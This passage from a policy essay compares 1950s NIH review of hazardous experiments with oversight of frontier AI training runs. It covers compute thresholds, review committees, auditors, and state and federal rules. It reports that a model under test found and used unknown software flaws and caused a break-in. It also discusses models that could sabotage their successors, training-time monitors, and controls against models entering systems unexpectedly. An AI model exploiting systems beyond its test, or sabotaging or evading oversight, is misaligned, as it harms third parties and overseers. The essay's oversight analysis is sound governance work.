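A lower threshold helps, but perhaps not for long. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a rate used in a worked example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. It would fall below the lower threshold soon after the second year. ARI accepts that the operation count is an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to adjust the threshold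 regularly.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his example of three Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A company could pass a review based on loss and then make the model much more capable without triggering another review, much as a specialist at the Clinical Center could have raised a dose halfway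 through a study.

The companies' own frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require stronger precautions. These are closer to the 1953 rules because they concern the danger itself. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research, but none for hacking.

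A threshold can also be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind models by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Even 50-fold growth in a year would not count as doubling. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

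A bigger problem, which Jordan's risk groups also had, is that developers usually have to test a model to learn what it can do, and the tests can be risky too. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws. A committee should want to see tests like that, because they are themselves experiments.

OpenAI partly dealt with the uncertainty by acting before it was sure. On August 7, 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It slowed the work then, and confirmed the rating on September 1. "Cannot rule out" is a better test than "unusual hazard", because a researcher who doesn't know how dangerous something is has to treat that as a reason for caution. Investigators at the Clinical Center had often treated a lack of known harm as a reason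 to go ahead.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

The 1953 rules required colleagues to consider a hazardous procedure before anyone carried it out. For an AI model, the equivalent review could come before training, internal deployment, or public release.

Review before release would be the easiest to organise, because releases are few and public. But it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, and it would miss models that companies use for months without releasing them. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news site. Anyone inside the company with access to that model had a more capable tool than any customer.

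Anthropic considers internal deployment, but it can publish its analysis afterwards. It promises a public analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. In its risk reports, published every three to six months, it also reviews whether past decisions to deploy such models internally still seem reasonable. Reviewing decisions afterwards is useful for learning from mistakes, but a model that could sabotage its successor might do so within the first 30 days.

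OpenAI's experience supports reviewing research as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, before the break-in, the company's monitoring concentrated on internal deployment and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The ExploitGym test fell into neither category. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment, starting with isolated computing environments for research.

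Review before training has an advantage because a company will find it much easier to change a plan than to leave a model unused after paying for a three-month run. The reviewers would have to work from forecasts, but Kaplan considers loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and researchers can try a method on a small model first.

### Who would read the plan

Microsoft and Google DeepMind have committees to protect the human participants in their studies. Most training runs have no human participants, so a company could have an excellent committee of this kind and still never review its most dangerous work.

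Some companies have set up broader bodies. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) mentions Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI, and DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee. The latter oversees DeepMind's human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its job differs from that of a hospital's institutional review board, despite the similar name.

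In 2019, Google announced a council of outsiders, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, then closed it a week later after people objected to some of the members. Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, blame Google's lack of openness about how it chose the members and the council's lack of clear authority. The first explanation is more convincing because the council hardly lasted long enough for unclear authority to cause problems.

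Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. One option is for the board to act as an IRB for safety and ethics in general, not only for human subjects, and review particular models and publications. It could check the company's own risk assessment, carry out another, or pay outsiders to do so.

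They also point out that a board can do harm, because the company's other teams may check their own work less carefully if they assume the board will catch mistakes. This is especially worrying if the board's members are part-time and can only glance at each plan. The same could have happened in Bethesda, where a committee's approval might have reassured an investigator who would otherwise have been nervous.

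Most of the people who know enough to review a frontier model work for the company that built it, so the reviewers and the researchers share an employer, as they did at the Clinical Center. Management can also reorganise its reviewers. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team remains. Outsiders had trouble telling whether one of the industry's best-known safety teams still existed.

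Anthropic has stricter rules for outside reviewers than NIH ever had for its committees. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a family or romantic relationship with anyone there, and their organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies. But a full outside review is automatic only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Otherwise, Anthropic must have all or part of a report reviewed only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, asks for it. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, and Anthropic admits that they may not finish before its board considers the report.

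Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, may be a better answer. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes their job as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring measures of AI progress. They can therefore find out about an experiment that nobody submitted for review, which the Clinical Research Committee could not do, but their job doesn't include approving experiments.

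Anthropic's ordinary staff can also now learn about risks and report problems in ways that nurses at the Clinical Center could not. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and anyone on the staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, such as a dangerous run that escaped review. If the complaint concerns the official in charge of the policy, at least one board member must be able to receive it.

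### Advice to a director and advice to a chief executive

NIH's committees could only advise, and a director decided. The leading AI companies mostly work the same way. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends decisions to the company's leadership, according to Longterm Wiki's outside summary of the company's framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the safety policy, make the final decision on risk reports and on any development or deployment that depends on them. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

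Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it themselves if the company's case rests heavily on a comparison with its rivals, such as the claim that its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. The exception is sensible because a company under competitive pressure would find that argument very tempting.

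A chief executive is under more of this pressure than the NIH Director was. The Director wanted experiments to succeed, but NIH would have survived if a hospital in Boston had tried a new heart drug first. Anthropic's next model has to compete for customers and investors, and the chief executive has to consider both when a committee recommends waiting.

Competition has changed what Anthropic promises. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads in developing a model that has crossed the automated research threshold, or when its rivals have strong protections that it has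 not yet matched. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument is stronger for AI than for medicine. A hospital that refused to inject its patients with cancer cells protected them from that experiment whatever other hospitals did, but an AI company that stops can't protect the public from other companies' models. Still, any company can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

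Companies have stopped work voluntarily, though. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company's own framework required it to slow development until Astra had the right safeguards. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

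These expensive decisions are evidence that safety frameworks are not only for show, but in each case the company's leaders presented the delay as their own choice. It is less clear what would happen if a committee wanted to stop and the chief executive did not. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations embarrassed Axon, but a committee can use that form of pressure only once.

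Drukarch and Viktorova want review committees with "binding authority", but they describe this as the power to make recommendations that influence projects. Stewart's 1966 order was ambiguous in the same way. A company that wants its committee to be able to stop a run should say plainly that the run cannot start without the committee's approval.

OpenAI has gone further than the 1953 rules in one respect, by planning for an emergency during an experiment. Automated monitors track its models in training and testing, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of an important security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. They do not need to persuade the chief executive first.

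### A training run under the 1953 rules

Suppose a company plans to spend six weeks training a model by reinforcement learning on 20,000 hacking exercises. The lead researcher expects the model to become much better at finding flaws in software, which would help defenders fix them. Two rival companies have published accounts of similar runs without mentioning any harm.

The 1953 rules, read literally, might not treat this run as hazardous, because they defined hazard as danger to the experiment's subject, and the run has no human subject. To be useful here, the rules need to define "subject" to include anyone whose computer the model might attack, during the experiment or later.

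With that change, the run clearly qualifies because it is meant to increase a dangerous ability, and the researcher must still submit the plan despite the rivals' reports. The researcher would describe the run's purpose, the results of smaller runs, the rivals' experience and, as far as possible, the dangers. These would include the model breaking out during training, someone stealing it, and a customer misusing it after release.

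The company's equivalent of an institute committee would then ask whether the run was necessary and how to make it safer. It might recommend cutting the machines off from the internet and starting with 2,000 exercises. It might also suggest that the researchers stop every week to test the model, and that someone from another team decide whether they could continue. These suggestions could do a lot of good even if the committee had no power to forbid the run.

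The head of research hired the lead researcher, set up the committee and promised customers a better model by the spring. The same person would receive the committee's recommendations and decide whether to go ahead with the run. If the committee advised against it, it could also recommend sending the plan to a more senior committee with outside experts, but the head of research would decide that too.

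The lead researcher might also avoid review by describing the project as a programming run. Finding flaws is part of programming, so a model that learns to write better code may also become better at hacking, even if no one intends it. The researcher could honestly believe that a run with 20,000 ordinary programming exercises was standard practice. Under the 1953 rules, no committee would learn of the run unless a director asked.

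In the Astra case, OpenAI paused its largest run and meanwhile did smaller-scale training, checked the model's behaviour and strengthened the isolation of its machines. It restarted the run on August 28, once new security and safety requirements were in place. A good institute committee might have recommended much the same. But OpenAI acted only after one of its tests had caused a break-in and another had suggested that Astra was dangerous, whereas the 1953 rules were meant to ensure that such risks were discussed before an experiment began.

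Anthropic has no capability threshold for hacking, so the invented run would not cross one. The run might still get a careful review, because the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions. That would depend on whether someone told the officer about the run and whether the officer considered it relevant.

### How many plans a committee can read

A committee at a frontier AI developer would face far more experiments than the NIH Clinical Center's committee did. Companies do not publish how many they run, so the figures here are assumptions.

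Suppose a committee has ten members who each spend 40 hours a week on reviews, or 400 hours in total. Two members each spend three hours reading a plan, and all ten then discuss it for 24 minutes. Each plan therefore takes ten hours of members' time, six for reading and four for discussion, so the committee can review 40 plans a week. Suppose also that the company has 1,000 researchers who each start five experiments a week. The committee could then review 40 of the 5,000 experiments, or 0.8 per cent. Reviewing them all would take 125 committees with 1,250 members in total, which is more than the number of researchers.

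AI is making the problem worse. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude's share of experiments may differ from its share of the work. If the two shares are equal, and people still lead 5,000 experiments a week while AI leads additional ones, the total is 5,000 divided by 0.74, or about 6,760. The table extends this calculation to larger shares, and its last column shows the committee's workload if only one experiment in 200 needs review.

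| Share of experiments led by AI | Experiments a week | Share the committee could review | Plans a week if one in 200 needs review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0.8% | 25 |
| 26% | 6,760 | 0.6% | 34 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0.4% | 50 |
| 90% | 50,000 | 0.08% | 250 |

With selective review, the committee can keep up until the company runs 8,000 experiments a week, which happens when AI leads 37.5 per cent of them. Claude's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, so the company might reach that point soon. ARI expects government examiners to have a similar problem and thinks they are more likely to lack time than expertise.

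The result depends heavily on what counts as an experiment. A medical protocol covers every patient in a study, and an AI committee could likewise review one plan for 100 related runs. The 5,000 weekly runs would then need only 50 plans, which is nearly manageable even if the committee reviews every one. But the committee would be approving runs that nobody had designed yet, so researchers would have to return for approval whenever they changed something important, as they must with an IRB.

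AI-led experiments also raise the question of who the principal investigator is. A company could require a named person to answer for each experiment that Claude leads, much as a physician or dentist had to answer for a physiologist's experiment at the Clinical Center. Otherwise the model leading an experiment might also be the first to judge whether it is hazardous.

### Should a committee see everything?

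The main argument for selective review is that ten people who try to read 5,000 plans a week will not read any of them properly. They will give a plan about hacking no more attention than one about spelling.

Delay is another argument against requiring full review for every experiment. Full review at American universities took 44 days on average in the RAND survey of IRBs, slightly longer than the six-week delay that Amodei called very substantial. A company that had to wait that long for every experiment would probably move the work elsewhere or relabel it to avoid review. Safety research would be delayed too. When OpenAI tightened its rules in August, it had to move safety and alignment experiments to more secure machines before they could resume, although it gave them priority.

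The argument against selective review is that whoever selects the experiments may choose badly. Suppose ten of the 5,000 weekly experiments are dangerous, and researchers submit 25 plans that include eight of those ten. The committee has time for 15 more and chooses them at random from the 4,975 that nobody submitted. Its chance of finding one of the two missing experiments is about 0.6 per cent each week, so it would find one roughly every three years, while about 300 dangerous experiments went ahead without review. Random checks are a poor way to find something this rare, though they might have worked well in Bethesda, where Shannon found that unreviewed nonstandard treatment was common.

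The size of an experiment is also a poor basis for choosing which ones to review. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way to separate research that makes AI more capable from a company's other research. They would rather include too much than too little, but they treat work that needs little computing as negligible. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to slow progress by limiting computing, but it would be a mistake for a safety committee, because a short test of a capable model with an internet connection may be more dangerous than a month of training without one.

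It is better to base review on facts that someone other than the researcher can check. NIH did this in 1954 when it sent every study of normal volunteers to the committee, however harmless the study seemed. OpenAI now has a similar rule for monitoring, which it requires for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. A researcher can't avoid the rule by deciding that a particular test is safe. The rule will cover many trivial experiments, as the volunteer rule did, but machines do most of the reading. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

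Monitoring starts when the experiment does, so it cannot replace a discussion of whether to run the experiment. But a company could use the same facts to decide which plans a committee must see, and could group related runs so the committee has time to read them. Researchers might still understate how capable a model was or what it could connect to. Embedded evaluators could catch this the way Shannon caught the problem at the Clinical Center, by reading plans that nobody had sent to the committee and asking the researchers about them.

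## Who sets the rules for AI researchers: their profession, their employer or the state

Outside evaluators can read an AI company's plans only as long as the company lets them. In the 1960s, NIH officials argued over whether researchers should follow their profession's rules or their institution's, and the government settled the argument by making institutions responsible and threatening to withhold their grants. Computing has weaker professional bodies than medicine, and the companies that train the most capable models do not depend on federal grants.

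### What the profession can enforce

The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, told members in its 2018 code of ethics to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, members should keep reassessing them while the system is in use, or not deploy it. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers promise to put public safety first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public.

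These rules are sensible, but expulsion is roughly the harshest penalty either society can impose, and AI companies do not generally require their researchers to be members.

New York's Board of Regents could discipline the two doctors in the Brooklyn cancer case because nobody may practise medicine there without a state licence. The state can't discipline AI researchers this way, because they don't need a licence to train a model. The council that sets America's engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 because hardly anyone took it.

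A licence for AI researchers would also serve a different purpose from a doctor's. Patients cannot easily tell a good surgeon from a bad one, but an AI company can judge the people it hires, so the licence would mainly protect strangers, as a driving licence does. That is a reasonable aim, but examiners would need agreed safe practices to test, and practice in AI changes every few months. It is also unclear who would need the licence for an experiment that Claude leads.

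Conferences have more influence than societies because many researchers want to publish at them. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the good and bad effects their work might have on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and if its technical reviews were strong, it went to a pool of ethics advisers. The advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. It did not reject papers solely because of their impact statements. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist.

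NeurIPS asked about a much wider range of harm than an IRB is allowed to consider. But an IRB reviews the plan for a study, and NeurIPS asked only after the researchers had finished the work, which was too late. Henry Beecher's proposal that medical journals refuse to publish unethical studies had the same drawback.

Authors may also be poor judges of what their work will lead to. Prunkl and colleagues cite a British trial in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list their projects' risks. Most listed fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who addressed larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

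A conference also has trouble enforcing a rule that its members have not agreed on. In 2015 the committee of SIGCOMM, an ACM conference on computer networks, debated at length whether to accept a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge, to check which websites could be reached. The committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy.

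AI companies can avoid all this by not publishing. Members of the profession can still speak together across employers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. This was a request to the state, and it created no rule that the signatories could enforce on one another.

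### Rules that come with the job

A company's safety framework is an almost pure example of place-based ethics, because it applies to everyone who works there, whatever their training, and stops applying when they leave. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, for example, no longer works under a threshold for models' hacking ability, because Anthropic's framework does not have one.

The employer can also change the rules. ARI complains that developers can revise their safety commitments at will, and Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026. Revision can be reasonable, because the first rule for a new technology will probably be wrong. But NIH made its rules for healthy volunteers stricter when it revised them, and it had no rival hospital to keep up with.

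Some commitments are so vague that a company could hardly break them and has little need to revise them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes such a commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Place-based rules are hardest for outsiders to judge when the employer and the researcher disagree about what the rules allow. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the press was reporting the case by October 2, 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that an outside AI safety organisation might have received some of the allegedly shared information.

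On October 9, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

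Korbak replied that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI had given him no more details. The three also published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

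Both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and he may still have told METR something he was not supposed to.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for strict rules. Its staff know about unreleased models and unfixed security flaws, and a careless disclosure could help a thief or a hacker. A company may also be more willing to give evaluators access if it trusts its staff to respect limits on what they pass on. And it might be unable to prove its charge publicly without revealing the information it wanted to protect.

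However, an evaluator relies heavily on staff who are willing to explain what went wrong. If they can lose their jobs over how they explain it, the cautious ones will have a lawyer review every answer. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because colleagues who don't know what was allowed will avoid saying even things that are.

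OpenAI wrote the policy and decided that the researchers had broken it, and METR had been investigating an incident at the company. An outside party could have judged whether the disclosures were proper, but OpenAI does not mention any such review in its account. The company could reduce this conflict of interest by agreeing with each evaluator beforehand on what staff may disclose and letting a third party decide disputes.

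A professional code would have given Korbak only limited help. The ACM tells members to report risks, but also to keep information confidential unless it is evidence of a violation, and then to disclose it only to appropriate authorities. It is debatable whether a private evaluator counts as an appropriate authority. The ACM also could not have given Korbak his job back, even if it had sided with him.

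State law leaves a similar gap. California protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Illinois has passed a law that will protect employees who disclose violations of its AI safety act. Both laws might fail to protect a researcher who tells an invited evaluator too much about an incident the company has already announced.

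### What could replace the grant

The threat to withhold grants worked in 1966 because universities and hospitals wanted federal money. To get a private AI company to comply, the government needs something else the company wants or fears.

Government contracts are the closest equivalent in AI to federal grants. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would require companies to pass certain checks before selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the gate relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The threat of losing government sales might also be weak, because an AI company can sell to other customers, whereas a university that lost its federal grants in 1966 could not easily replace them. Refusing to buy the best models would also hurt the government if it needs them for its own work.

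A procurement rule would do more if the contract required a company to review all its hazardous experiments, not only those behind the product on sale. A university's assurance likewise had to cover the entire institution.

Licensing is a stronger threat because a company that cannot release a model cannot sell it to the public, at least in the United States. The government already uses something like it. In August 2026 ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A company can hardly design its experiments to meet unpublished criteria, so a written licensing rule could be both safer and fairer to companies. But most experiments, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, take place before a company needs a licence to release the model, so licensing would govern them only if the regulator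 also asked how the company ran them.

Liability means that people harmed by an AI system can make its developer pay. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make such lawsuits easier. The threat of lawsuits could give a company its own reason to review experiments, much as it did at NIH, and the government would not need to know which experiments are dangerous. Liability suits a case like Hugging Face, which had an obvious victim and culprit. It is less suitable for a virus that a stranger designs with a model's help, because the victims might never learn which model was used, and the damage might exceed what any company could pay.

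An audit checks whether a company keeps its promises, which nobody did systematically in 1966. But an auditor can only report a breach, so someone else has to be willing to impose a penalty.

### Promises with dates

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

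The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. They must also announce by then how they will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They promised to have minimum internal standards for these controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

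Four weeks is a short time to hire an auditor, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also choose the auditors, who therefore have the same reason to be lenient as commercial review boards. The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. While the Accord is not binding, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's goodwill, which may matter a lot if the administration could delay the company's next release.

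### California, New York and Illinois

Three states require large AI developers to have safety frameworks. California's law, SB 53, came first, in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a framework must cover catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models as well as from public release, though the company may black out trade secrets and security details. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical and says OpenAI supports them as the basis for a national standard.

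*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends California's approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may soon be useless, but that waiting for certainty may be dangerous. The state's SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and lets government check what they say. Experts do change employers, however. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic, another California's emergency services office, and an adviser OpenAI.

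ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations.

Illinois kept its audit requirement over the objections of several technology industry groups, though Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from 2028 a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent auditor check each year whether it has complied with the act. The auditor must explain every deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

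The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the leading companies it is a far smaller share. By contrast, a university that ignored the 1966 policy could have lost all its Public Health Service money for research on people. Public embarrassment may worry AI companies more than the fine.

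The laws also have a familiar problem with the threshold that determines which models they cover. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models did not reach that number.

The NYU center notes that the Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for hacking ability before its staff use it, and tests 19 models out of 20. Another promises to test models "where appropriate", and tests five out of 20. An auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company but might find none at the second, which tested far fewer models. The audit could therefore encourage companies to promise less.

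ARI wants one check on whether a developer follows its framework and another on whether the framework meets a federal minimum. Private auditors would never do the second check. Government examiners would do both at first, an arrangement ARI compares to the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of large banks. If enough competent private auditors emerged, each developer would eventually choose one for each type of risk, and the government would assign a second. A developer could still pick a friendly auditor, but the assigned one might contradict it. The government would accredit these auditors, so they might need something like a professional licence before AI researchers do.

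### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act that would have overridden some.

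The table compares them with the Accord and the Illinois law.

| Measure | Who checks the company | What the government can do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | No stated penalty | Voluntary; first deadlines December 31 |
| Illinois law | Auditor the company hires | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Signed in July; audits from 2028 |
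| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, without which a company cannot release a model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Set standards, impose civil penalties and block models | Discussion draft |

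The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring review of experiments. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment, not only before release, and the company could not send them away. The government could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But the tests would come after training, so the bill would not guarantee that anyone outside the company discussed a dangerous training run before it began.

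Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft has only one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, most of it would apply from July 2028, six months after the audits begin in Illinois.

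The companies are also trying to shape the law. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Companies know things that legislators need to hear, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois audit. But companies have an obvious interest in rules they already follow. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, urged senators to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards.

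### Who would answer for a bad experiment?

Stark argues that the 1966 policy let NIH push responsibility onto the institutions it funded. A law requiring AI companies to review their own experiments could likewise let today's government push responsibility onto those companies.

The Accord looks most open to this charge. The company forms the team, hires the auditor and convenes the board committee, while the White House announces the dates. If a model broke into a hospital's computers in 2027, officials could say that the company had an auditor. The Public Health Service at least had to read and approve each institution's assurance before paying for research. The company might also document every step of its internal review carefully because the records would help it in court. Many universities did much the same after the crackdown that began in 1998.

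The case for required review starts with who funds the research. The Public Health Service had helped to fund the injections in Brooklyn, so it had some responsibility to pass on to others. AI companies pay for most of their own experiments and know far more about them than any official does, so making them answer for the results puts responsibility where it mostly belongs. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) likewise states that collective safety "will depend in part on" the developers.

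A written duty to review also gives employees and officials grounds to act when a review is skipped. If a company has promised that a committee will read every plan for a hacking experiment, an employee can report a plan that the committee never read, and an attorney general can sue where the law makes the promise enforceable. Without such a promise, the company could make a terrible decision without breaking any rule.

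Required review would probably make companies more accountable if the government also kept a decision for itself, such as whether a company's review procedure was good enough or whether a model could go into use. The Accord leaves the government no such decision, and the Illinois law leaves it only a small one, since the state can punish a company for breaking its promises but not for promising too little.

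But government approval can also shift responsibility from a company to the state. Under the MONITOR Act, a company whose model caused a disaster could reply that the regulator had approved it. The SAFE AI Act would combine government testing with liability for developers whose models unintentionally harm others. The bill's final text would determine whether a company could still use the government's approval as an excuse.
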